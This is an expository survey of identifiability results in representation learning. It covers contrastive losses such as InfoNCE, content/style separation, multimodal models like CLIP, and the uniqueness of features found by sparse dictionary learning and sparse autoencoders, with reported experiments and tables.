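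The rotation remains because the von Mises-Fisher distribution treats all directions alike. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a version for factors spread evenly over a box or another convex shape. In this version, the density of partners falls exponentially with the distance between them, and the loss uses that distance instead of the dot product. In general, this determines the factors up to an invertible matrix and a shift. But if the distance is, for example, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, only the order, signs and scale of the factors remain unknown. This is because the points at a given distance from the origin form a diamond, and most rotations don't map the diamond onto itself.

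### Experiments that follow and break the assumptions

Zimmermann and colleagues mixed ten simulated factors with a random neural network and trained an encoder on the results. When all the assumptions held, a linear regression from the learned vectors to the true factors had an R² of 99.4%, compared with 67.0% for a regression on the unprocessed mixtures. Changing the distribution of positive pairs or drawing the factors from a Gaussian instead of uniformly barely affected the score. However, recovery collapsed when the factors varied less overall than they did within positive pairs, because positive pairs were then no more alike than negative pairs.

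They also created 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 computer-generated images of an object under a spotlight. Ten factors control the object's position and rotation, the colours of the object and the ground, and the position and colour of the light. The possible values of these factors fill a box. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching learned coordinate. This average is high only if the encoder finds the individual axes.

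| How partners differ | Encoder's output space | R² of linear regression | Match with single factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian steps | Box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Laplace steps, though the loss assumes Gaussian ones | Box | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian steps | Unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Gaussian steps | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

The third row shows the expected rotation, because Gaussian steps don't reveal the axes when the factors aren't confined to a box. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that recovery still works when the assumptions are severely violated. The first three rows support this, but in the last row, which is the closest to how engineers use InfoNCE, the encoder's vectors explain less than half of the variance in the factors.

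The form of the loss can matter on real data too. Zimmermann and colleagues used silhouettes of pedestrians from street videos, which show the occasional jumps that Klindt and colleagues measured. For frames 0.05 seconds apart, representations trained with a loss based on the Laplace distribution, which allows for such jumps, matched single factors with an average correlation of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for a Gaussian loss.

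### Augmentations that change some factors more than others

A photograph's augmented copies don't differ equally in all respects. Cropping to a tiny area changes an object's apparent position and size drastically, blurring changes its sharpness moderately, and neither is meant to change what the object is. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, therefore gave each factor its own concentration λᵢ, so that partners have a density proportional to

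exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ(z̃ᵢ − zᵢ)²).

Their loss, anisotropic InfoNCE, replaces the dot product with a weighted squared distance of the same form and learns the weights along with the encoder. They proved that an optimal encoder can rotate factors into one another only if those factors have equal concentrations. If all the concentrations differ, only the order and signs of the factors remain unknown, so unequal augmentations can help determine the axes.

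In simulations with five stable factors and five that varied more between partners, the new loss recovered both groups, while ordinary InfoNCE recovered almost nothing about the more variable group. In another test, a decoder turned ten factors with different concentrations into images of handwritten digits. The R² was 99.7% with the new loss and 77.4% with ordinary InfoNCE.

Nobody knows the true factors behind ordinary photographs, so Rusak and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could detect the augmentations, such as a change in brightness or hue, from a network's representation. Random guessing would be right half the time.

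| Data set | Loss | Accuracy on object classes | Average accuracy on augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Anisotropic | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | Anisotropic | 59.0% | 79.3% |

The new loss preserved more information about the augmentations but made the representation worse for recognising objects. To find out why, Rusak and colleagues repeated the digit experiment and changed only the source of the pairs. With pairs drawn from the assumed distribution, the loss recovered the factors perfectly without hurting classification. With real augmentations, the R² was only 0.44 (0.34 for ordinary InfoNCE), and classification accuracy fell from 97% to 94%. The factors of augmented digits didn't follow the assumed bell shape and sometimes formed two separate clusters. On computer-generated scenes, the conflict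 between recovery and classification disappeared when they used one kind of augmentation at a time. But this doesn't solve the problem for photographs, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 48.6% with colour changes alone.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues studied pairs whose partners never differ in some factors. Their condition for recovering distances is that the pairing process can start from almost any image and reach every region of the factor space that the data occupy. The von Mises-Fisher distribution meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere. Changing only an image's colour doesn't meet it, because that never turns a cat into a dog. They proved that when the condition fails, an encoder that distorts distances can have a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. For example, if partners differ in colour but never in shape, an encoder can lower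 its loss by placing colours closer together and shapes further apart. In the extreme case, the optimal encoder drops the changing factors altogether. A corrected loss makes undistorted encoders optimal, but distorted ones can be optimal too, so the network's architecture has to rule those out.

### Collapsed dimensions and the discarded head

The theorem implies that an optimal encoder uses every dimension, but trained encoders often don't. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that its 128-dimensional output vectors had almost no variance in some directions. They call this dimensional collapse and identify two causes.

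The first is strong augmentation. Take an encoder with one weight matrix W and augmentations that add random noise to the input. During training,

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁),

where Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the data and Σ₁ a weighted covariance of the noise. If the data have variance 1 in some direction and the noise has variance 4, the weights for that direction shrink like exp(−3t), assuming the covariances stay fixed. This is a case of augmentations that affect directions unequally, so the theorem of 2021 doesn't cover it.

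Collapse can also occur with weak augmentation if the encoder has two or more layers. A direction's weights then grow faster the larger they already are, so directions with the smallest weights fall far behind, much as word2vec learns weak directions late. In this case, training hasn't reached the optimum that the theorem assumes.

Engineers limit the damage with a projection head, a few extra layers between the main network (the backbone) and the loss. After training, they discard the head and use the backbone's output. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that collapse occurs after the head but not before it. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with several different heads and measured how well a linear classifier could recognise ImageNet classes from the backbone's output.

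| Head during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
| Trainable matrix | 61.1% |
| None, with the loss applied to only some of the coordinates | 62.7% |
| Two layers with a nonlinearity | 66.5% |

An orthogonal head hardly helps, since the backbone can learn to undo a rotation. A head that discards some coordinates before the loss is computed helps much more. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of identifying cat breeds by coat colour. Without a head, training with colour changes forces the backbone to ignore colour. A linear head W computes the similarity of two backbone vectors b and b⁺ as bᵀWᵀWb⁺. If W sends the colour direction to zero, the backbone can store colour along that direction without affecting the loss. This explains why the backbone is more useful than the head's output, but it also means the loss doesn't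 constrain how the backbone represents colour.

The theorems about InfoNCE describe the output of the projection head, which practitioners usually discard after training. In the ImageNet model that Rusak and colleagues trained with ordinary InfoNCE, class accuracy was 68.2% before the head and 57.7% after it. After the head, where their theorem applies, switching to the anisotropic loss lowered class accuracy to 26.7% and raised average accuracy on augmentations only from 53.0% to 57.1%.

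### Recovering factors from class labels

A theorem about ordinary classifiers avoids this mismatch because it concerns the layer just before the output, which people do use. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each class c has a true unit vector v_c. The factors z of an image in that class follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution around v_c, and a continuous, one-to-one mixing function turns them into the image. The differences between the class vectors must span the factor space, which is the diversity condition applied to the true process instead of the trained model. If a network with a linear output layer then reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, its representation f(x) is a linear function of z.

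When the classes are equally common, the likelihood-ratio proof shows why. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds between two classes are

log[p(c|x)/p(c₀|x)] = κ z·(v_c − v_c₀).

An optimal classifier has the same log-odds, which it computes as f(x)·(w_c − w_c₀), where the w's are its output weights. This equation also connected two language models with the same predictions, except that here the true factors replace the second model's embedding. Reizinger and colleagues first proved the result for DIET, a method that treats every training image as its own class and gives its augmented copies the same label. Supervised learning is the case where the labels are ordinary classes.

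In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, regressing the factors on the representation gave an R² of 99.8%. It fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% when the images of each class were much more tightly clustered. Replacing the von Mises-Fisher distribution with a Gaussian made little difference, but a Laplace distribution lowered R² to 85.4%.

The condition on class vectors is more demanding than Reizinger and colleagues suggest when they infer that almost any classification task is enough to recover the factors. If lighting varies in the same way in every class, the class vectors don't differ along the lighting direction, and the log-odds carry no information about lighting.

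In their tests on images, they trained networks to name the category of simple objects, then predicted other factors linearly from the representation. On a set of flat shapes called dSprites, the predicted horizontal position had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. But dSprites has only three shapes, whose vectors have at most two independent differences, and every shape appears at every position. The theorem therefore can't explain why the representation preserved position, which was also easy to predict from the raw pixels (0.92). Object size in a set of three-dimensional scenes was much harder to predict from the pixels (0.21) than from the representation (0.99), but size is unrelated to category there too. Something other than the class labels, perhaps the convolutional architecture, must have preserved these factors.

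For real photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people have marked properties such as unusual brightness, texture or shape. Linear classifiers predicted most of these properties better than chance from two networks trained to classify ImageNet images. However, some properties, including brightness, could also be predicted from raw pixels or an untrained network.

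## What can be recovered from two views of the same thing?

The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues assumes that every factor can differ between the two views. In practice, people design augmentations to change some factors and preserve others, such as the kind of object. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) bases its theory on this distinction.

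### Content and style

The theory divides the factors behind an image into two blocks. The content c is the same in both views, while the style s may change. If f is the mixing function, the two views are

x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃).

The factors can be statistically dependent, and content can influence style, as an animal's species influences its colour. The main conditions are that f is smooth and invertible, the factors are continuous, and every style factor has some chance of changing to any value close to its old one. A factor that never changes between the two views counts as content by definition, so the choice of augmentations determines which factors are content.

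The theory assumes little about how the factors are distributed, so it guarantees only block identifiability, which is weaker than recovery up to a rotation. An encoder has block identifiability if its output is h(c), where c is the content and h is some invertible function. The output then contains all the information about the content and nothing about the style beyond what the content implies, but no single coordinate has a guaranteed meaning. For example, if the content is an object's size and height above the ground, the encoder could output their sum and difference, or any nonlinear mixture from which we can compute both. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) aims to identify single content factors by designing the augmentations for that purpose.

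### Why alignment and entropy isolate the content

Let n be the number of content factors, and let the encoder g turn each image into n numbers between 0 and 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues study encoders that minimise

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term measures alignment and is zero when both views of each image always get the same vector. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would make this term zero, so the second term rewards entropy H, which measures how evenly the vectors spread over the n-dimensional cube. The maximum of H is zero, which it reaches when the spread is perfectly even.

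The lowest possible loss is therefore zero. An encoder can reach it by recovering the content and converting it to percentiles, as in Darmois's construction with height and weight. Every other optimal encoder must also map both views to the same vector and spread its vectors evenly.

Suppose an optimal encoder's output depended on a style factor such as brightness. Since the output is smooth, it would change with brightness throughout some region of the factor space. Pairs of views that differ in brightness within that region occur with positive probability and would get different vectors, so the alignment term would be above zero and the encoder wouldn't be optimal. The output therefore depends only on the content. It must also depend on every content factor, because a smooth function of fewer than n factors can't fill an n-dimensional cube.

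An even spread doesn't determine the individual factors, because the three-step construction from nonlinear independent component analysis turns evenly spread factors into evenly spread mixtures. Applying it to the encoder's output therefore leaves the loss at zero.

The original proof has a gap in its last step, which concludes that h is invertible. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two content factors, u and v, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The encoder first maps each pair (u, v) to a point on a disc, at distance √u from the centre and at an angle that makes two full turns as v goes from 0 to 1. These points cover the disc evenly, and a second smooth map turns the disc back into an evenly covered square. This encoder has the lowest possible loss, but it gives (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5,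 0.6) the same vector. The proof therefore shows only that the encoder distinguishes almost every content value from those close to it. The same objection applies to later theorems that use this argument, but not to another theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which requires an invertible encoder and needs no entropy term.

This loss also differs from the InfoNCE loss that engineers use. As the number of negatives grows without limit, InfoNCE approaches a similar sum of two terms, but Cai and colleagues point out that its second term measures spread through averages over a fixed distance instead of through entropy. The two losses needn't have the same optimal encoders.

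### Tests with known factors

In simulations with five content and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders with InfoNCE and then predicted the factors from the encoders' output. The R² for content was between 0.98 and 1.00, so these encoders evidently didn't learn anything like the double-covered disc. The R² for style was below 0.1 when the factors were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. This is compatible with the theorem, because style can then be partly predicted from content.

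An encoder whose output has fewer than n coordinates can store only part of the content. If the output has more than n, the encoder uses the extra coordinates for style, because this raises the entropy.

They also created Causal3DIdent, a version of 3DIdent with seven kinds of object, in which some factors depend on others. For instance, the hares tend to blend in with their surroundings. They made pairs either by changing the factors directly and rendering a new image or by applying ordinary augmentations to the original image. The table gives accuracy for the object's class and R² for the other factors.

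| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Rotation changed directly | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

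The encoders reliably discarded the hues that changed between views, but they kept content less reliably. None of these augmentations is meant to change the class, yet with small crops alone the class accuracy was 0.14, no better than guessing among seven classes. The encoder had learned the background hue, which is visible in almost any crop and helps to match the views. Adding colour distortion made the hue useless for matching, and the encoder then learned the class.

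The first two rows also show that training didn't retain all the content, though it removed style as the theorem predicts. When only the hues change, rotation is content, and the encoder's eight outputs are enough for all eight content factors. But the R² for rotation was 0.30, hardly higher than the 0.28 when rotation changed. Since an object's typical rotation depended on its class, the encoder may have learned little about rotation beyond what the class implies.

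### Images and captions

An augmented photograph is still a photograph, so one mixing function can describe both views. An image and its caption arise in different ways, and each has features with no counterpart in the other. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, therefore use two mixing functions:

x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁) and x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂).

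The new blocks m₁ and m₂ each affect only one modality. For an image and its caption, m₁ might be the camera angle and m₂ the choice of phrasing. Each modality has its own encoder, and the loss compares their outputs. Much as before, if one encoder's output depended on m₁, the other couldn't match it, because m₁ has no effect on x₂. The theorem is that both encoders identify the content block, subject to the gap that Cai and colleagues found.

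To test this, Daunhawer and colleagues paired computer-generated images with written descriptions. Each description correctly gave the object's shape and approximate position. It also named the object's colour using a randomly chosen palette, so the same object might be "brown" in one caption and "beige" in another, which made colour a style factor. The encoders learned shape and position well once their outputs had three or four dimensions. With enough dimensions, they also learned the object's colour. Even with larger outputs, they mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which the text never mentioned.

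The text encoder kept some information specific to text. From the encoder's output, a classifier could tell which of five types of phrasing a caption used with 48% to 80% accuracy, depending on the size of the output. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors. That assumption limits how far the theorem applies to text in general.

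### Three views and four factors

A patient might have an X-ray, a scan and a blood test, each of which depends on only some aspects of the patient's health. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to any number of such views. If S_k is the set of factors that affect view k, the content of a group of views is the intersection of their sets.

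Suppose we have a photograph, a sound recording and a caption of the same dog. The photograph depends on the dog's size, colour and distance, the recording on its size, distance and mood, and the caption on its size, colour and mood.

| Views compared | Content block |
|---|---|
| Photograph and recording | Size and distance |
| Photograph and caption | Size and colour |
| Recording and caption | Size and mood |
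| All three | Size |

Comparing all three views at once isolates size but loses the other factors. Similarly, *DISCERN* (2026) notes that in medical data, evidence that appears in only two of three tests can't be recovered from what all three have in common.

Comparing the pairs as well recovers more but doesn't fully separate the factors. The photograph and the recording determine size and distance only as a block, so the encoders could store "distance plus size" instead of distance without raising the loss. They couldn't mix in colour, because the recording contains no information about it. Distance, colour and mood are therefore each determined up to a function that may also involve size.

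Training separate encoders for every group of views soon becomes impractical, since ten views form 1,013 groups of two or more. Yao and colleagues proved that one encoder per view is enough. For each group, the method learns a list of zeros and ones that selects the coordinates to align, and a penalty favours selecting as many as possible. The method requires knowing the number of factors behind each view, but not the sizes of the shared blocks.

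The entropy term must also change. The coordinates are independent in an evenly filled cube, but a dog's size and mood may be related. Yao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term to a further transformation of each encoder's output, so the output's own coordinates can be dependent.

### Captions that omit or misstate factors

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that someone who designs an augmentation can choose what it leaves unchanged. But when the views occur naturally, as with photographs and captions from the web, the claim that they share some content is a hypothesis that needs its own argument.

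Cai and colleagues model captions that omit or misstate factors of an image. For example, the caption "a red cat" for an image of a large black cat omits the cat's size and misstates its colour. They prove that optimal encoders depend only on the factors that captions always include and never misstate. An omitted factor can't affect the text encoder's output, so an image encoder that responded to it would lose alignment. The image encoder would also lose alignment if it responded to a factor that captions sometimes replace with a random value.

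In one simulation with ten factors, the captions omitted two and often misstated two others. When the factors were independent, predicting them from the image encoder's output gave an R² of at most 0.01 for these four and at least 0.95 for the other six. When the factors depended on one another, the R² for the four rose to between 0.57 and 0.68. The encoder needn't have stored the four separately, because the six accurately captioned factors already carried information about them.

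The theorem's conclusion about misstated factors is probably too strict for real captions. It excludes a factor even if captions misstate it only one time in a thousand. The experiments used much higher error rates. The simulation added noise to each affected factor 75% of the time, and a test on real photographs replaced the factor's value with a random one 90% of the time. Daunhawer and colleagues' colour names were inconsistent but informative, and their encoders learned colour when they had enough capacity.

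Omissions can also be useful. In another simulation, Cai and colleagues changed the distribution of two factors after training. Classifiers handled the change better when the captions had omitted or misstated suitable factors, because the encoder had learned to ignore them. For a general-purpose model, the same omissions are a drawback because nobody knows in advance which factors later tasks will need.

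### What this predicts for CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained with a symmetric version of InfoNCE on images and captions from the web. The theory predicts that CLIP need not represent a factor that captions never mention, even if the factor is obvious in the images. More detailed captions would help, but more pairs of the same kind wouldn't, because the optimal encoders depend on how captions relate to images and not on the number of examples.

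The theorem requires the output to have exactly as many dimensions as there are accurately captioned factors, and nobody knows that number for web data. The prediction doesn't seem to depend heavily on this condition, though. When Cai and colleagues gave an encoder five output dimensions for three independent captioned factors, the R² for each omitted factor was still at most 0.04.

They also tested whether two OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on the LAION-400M data set, could recognise 146 visual concepts in photographs from Flickr, and counted how often LAION-400M captions mention these concepts. The average colour appears in 2.16% of captions and the average object in 1.63%, but the average image-editing effect appears in only 0.0118%. Both models did better on frequently mentioned groups, such as animals and objects, than on rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions and personality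 traits judged from appearance.

This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. Emotions may be harder to see than animals, and rarely mentioned concepts may also be rare in the images. The test also asked the models to match images with concept names, so a model could fail because its text encoder handles the name badly, even if its image encoder represents the concept. Finally, the theorem assumes that captions omit a concept completely, but these concepts were mentioned occasionally. In a data set of 400 million pairs, 0.0118% is about 47,000 captions per concept.

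A better test would train a classifier on the image vectors alone to detect a factor that captions never mention. Its success would refute the theory only if the factor were unrelated to everything in the captions, since a classifier can partly predict sunshine from vectors that encode beaches. The theory applies only to the final vectors that CLIP compares. Earlier layers of the image encoder may retain factors missing from those vectors, as SimCLR's backbone retains information that its projection head discards.

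## When are the features found by sparse dictionary learning unique?

Many interpretability researchers think that a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, and so more than independent component analysis can find. They call this superposition. The directions of the features must then overlap. In this picture, an activation vector x with N coordinates is a sum

x = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K,

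where K is larger than N. The columns of the dictionary D, called atoms, are the directions of the features, usually scaled to length 1. The code z lists how strongly each feature is present. It is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its entries are non-zero.

Sparsity makes the features readable. Suppose a single coordinate x stores one feature as positive values and another as negative values. If both features are rare, they seldom occur together, so two ReLUs can read them as max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this recovers almost all of the variance of both features as they become rarer, whereas every linear readout misses at least half.

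An interpreter has to infer both the dictionary D and the code z from the activations. The features are unique, except for their order, scale and sign, if the activations determine the dictionary and each activation determines its code once the dictionary is known.

### Unique codes from a known dictionary

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If only one feature can be active at a time, the activation (0.6, 0.8) must come from feature 3. If two can be active, it could also be 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so the code is ambiguous even though we know the dictionary.

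The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. It is 3 here, because no two atoms are parallel but the three are dependent. Every k-sparse code is unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. Suppose Dz = Dz′ for two k-sparse codes. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If z − z′ weren't zero, 2k or fewer atoms would be dependent. Conversely, if 2k atoms are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of that equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

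Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary passes this test if N is at least 2k. But checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

Mutual coherence, written μ, is easier to compute and is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. If s atoms are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero. The dot product of that sum with the atom that has the largest weight is also zero, so the other s − 1 terms must cancel that weight. Each is at most μ times as large, so (s − 1)μ ≥ 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the weaker condition μ(k − 1) < 1, but the three atoms above satisfy it with μ = 0.8 and k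 = 2, and the code is still ambiguous.

The coherence test is too strict for dictionaries of realistic size. With 40 active features, it requires μ to be below 1/79, or 0.013. But Lloyd Welch's 1974 bound implies that any 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033. No dictionary of that size can pass the test, although almost all such dictionaries have unique codes.

Neither measure says what happens when reconstruction is imperfect. For that, researchers use the restricted isometry property, which requires that

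(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse z. If it holds for all 2k-sparse vectors with δ < 1, and two k-sparse codes both reconstruct x with an error of at most ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart. The codes are then at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. With δ = 0.75, this is 4ε, and with δ = 0.99 it is 20ε. Verifying the property directly means checking every set of 2k atoms, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 among 4,096.

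### Data that determine the dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011) introduce their theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* with the simple case k = 1, where every activation is a multiple of a single atom. If every activation is also a multiple of a single atom in a second dictionary of the same size, each true atom must be parallel to an atom in the second dictionary. Two true atoms can't be parallel to the same one, because they would then be parallel to each other and the spark would be 2. So the dictionaries match, apart from order and scale.

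When k = 2, activations with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane, and those with features 1 and 3 active lie in another. A rival dictionary has finitely many pairs of atoms, so given enough activations in the first plane, several must use the same pair, which must then span that plane. The same applies to the second plane. The two planes meet in the line along d₁. Hillar and Sommer proved that such intersections determine all the atoms for any k, provided the true dictionary has a spark above 2k.

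The theorems differ in what they require of the data. The table gives the number of examples sufficient for each theorem, where C is the number of ways to choose k features from K.

| Theorem | Examples | With K = 16, k = 3 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | (k + 1)C | 2,240 | Every set of k features occurs; the rival dictionary and codes meet similar conditions |
| Hillar and Sommer | kC² | 940,800 | Every set of k features occurs; the rival need only be k-sparse and of the same size |
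| Garfinkle and Hillar | K(k − 1)C + K | 17,936 | K suitable sets of features occur; noise is allowed |

The theorem in the first row comes from Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein's *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (2006). Hillar and Sommer also showed that this theorem's smaller number of examples is enough, with no conditions on the rival, if the codes are drawn at random. Even so, with 4,096 features and 40 active at once, C exceeds 10⁹⁶, so no collection of text could satisfy the first two theorems. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the theorems are more useful for showing which combinations have to occur.

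Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem assumes the singleton intersection property, which means that for each feature, the sets of active features that include it have no other feature in common. If 100 features are arranged in a 10-by-10 grid and one whole row or column is active at a time, 20 sets are enough to satisfy this property. The theorem also applies when the learned dictionary is too large. In the grid example, a dictionary with 10 surplus atoms is guaranteed to contain 90 of the true ones, up to an error proportional to the noise.

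Features that always occur together violate the property. If features 1 and 2 are never apart, we can replace their atoms with d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ (rescaled), because

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(z₁ − z₂)(d₁ − d₂).

The new code has two active atoms, like the old one, and reconstructs the data equally well. The data determine the plane but not the axes within it, as in the rotation problem of factor analysis. One-way dependence causes a similar ambiguity. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", the data determine the animal direction but not whether the other atom should be the dog direction or a mixture of the two. A sparsity penalty may even favour the mixture, since one atom can then represent both features, an effect interpretability researchers call absorption.

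All these theorems fix k in advance, but nobody knows k or K for a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, therefore compared dictionaries of different sizes. They proved that if every combination of k features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other well-conditioned dictionary can reconstruct the activations exactly with fewer than k active atoms per input. Under the same conditions, a well-conditioned dictionary with fewer atoms in total must sometimes use at least 2k at once to reconstruct them exactly.

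### Autoencoders that disagree

In practice, researchers look for dictionaries with sparse autoencoders. The usual kind computes

z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, D and b to bring x̂ close to x. The encoder makes one matrix multiplication and one selection, instead of searching for the best code.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features across each pair to maximise average similarity, and counted a match as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a small language model, Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders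 with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even when they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. Many of these unshared features had good verbal explanations, so interpretable features were not necessarily reproducible.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features. The two results are partly compatible, because the mean can be high even when many pairs fall below a threshold. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the mean would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, which Paulo and Belrose found raises agreement,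 and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less consistent than older ones that use ReLU and a penalty on the size of the code, but Song and colleagues found the opposite, and this conflict remains unresolved.

Both groups related agreement to how often a feature is active. Song and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common ones. They also had a language model rate how similar the written explanations of paired features were, from 1 to 10. The most similar group of pairs scored 8.3 and the least similar 1.7, so the disagreement extends to what the features appear to mean.

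Song and colleagues applied the dictionary uniqueness theorem to TopK autoencoders to explain why consistency is possible. They argue that training encourages a round-trip property, meaning that encoding Dz returns z, and that this implies D has a spark above 2k. The implication holds if the property holds for every k-sparse code. But perfect reconstruction guarantees the property only for codes that occur in the data, and trained autoencoders don't reconstruct perfectly.

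### Stable atoms and unstable codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) apply the distinction between statistical and structural identifiability to autoencoders. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if a single signed permutation brings both the atoms and the codes of any two runs into close agreement. They require both because agreement on the atoms doesn't ensure agreement on the codes.

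The proof constructs a dictionary that contains, for example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. One encoder can always use the first pair and another the second. The two encoders then share a dictionary and make identical reconstructions, but have no active atom in common. The full version is an extreme case because all its atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions, so the proof shows that this failure can happen but not that it is common.

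Nelson and colleagues then looked for a condition that rules out this failure and is easier to check than restricted isometry. Their approximate version covers only combinations that occur. For any two observed codes, it takes the atoms that are active in either and requires the isometry inequality to hold for those atoms. A dictionary can therefore contain dependent atoms as long as the data never bring them together. The theorem also assumes:

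- For every feature, two observed sets of active features have only that feature in common, and any two features also occur in separate, non-overlapping sets.
- The codes for each active set vary enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space.
- Both autoencoders reconstruct every activation with a small error, using the best coefficients for the atoms they select.

The proof is a version of the intersecting-planes argument that allows for error. Activations that share an active set in both autoencoders span nearly the same subspace in each. If two active sets in the first autoencoder share only feature i, the isometry condition forces the corresponding sets in the second to share exactly one atom, which must lie close to dᵢ. Once the atoms match, the same condition forces the codes to match. All the discrepancies approach zero as the reconstruction error does.

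While formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original diversity assumption was too weak. It guaranteed varied codes with the same active set in the first autoencoder, but the proof needs codes that share an active set in the second autoencoder too. The list above gives the corrected assumption.

The theorem requires far more accuracy than current autoencoders achieve. For activations of length 1 and k = 40, its formal bound requires every error to be below roughly 0.01. The most accurate language-model autoencoder in the experiments had a typical error of 0.38. The theorem therefore explains what could make codes stable, but it doesn't guarantee that they are stable in these models.

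The experiments tested three changes to a TopK autoencoder, added one after another. The first allows negative coefficients, so one atom can represent a direction and its opposite. The second penalises atoms that score highly on the same input unless they are nearly perpendicular. The third replaces the single encoding step with five steps that refine the code. The table shows results for artificial data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, and for activations from Pythia-160M. Overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

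| Data | Autoencoder | Squared error | Similarity of atoms | Overlap of active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Artificial | + negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Artificial | + penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Artificial | + five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | + negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
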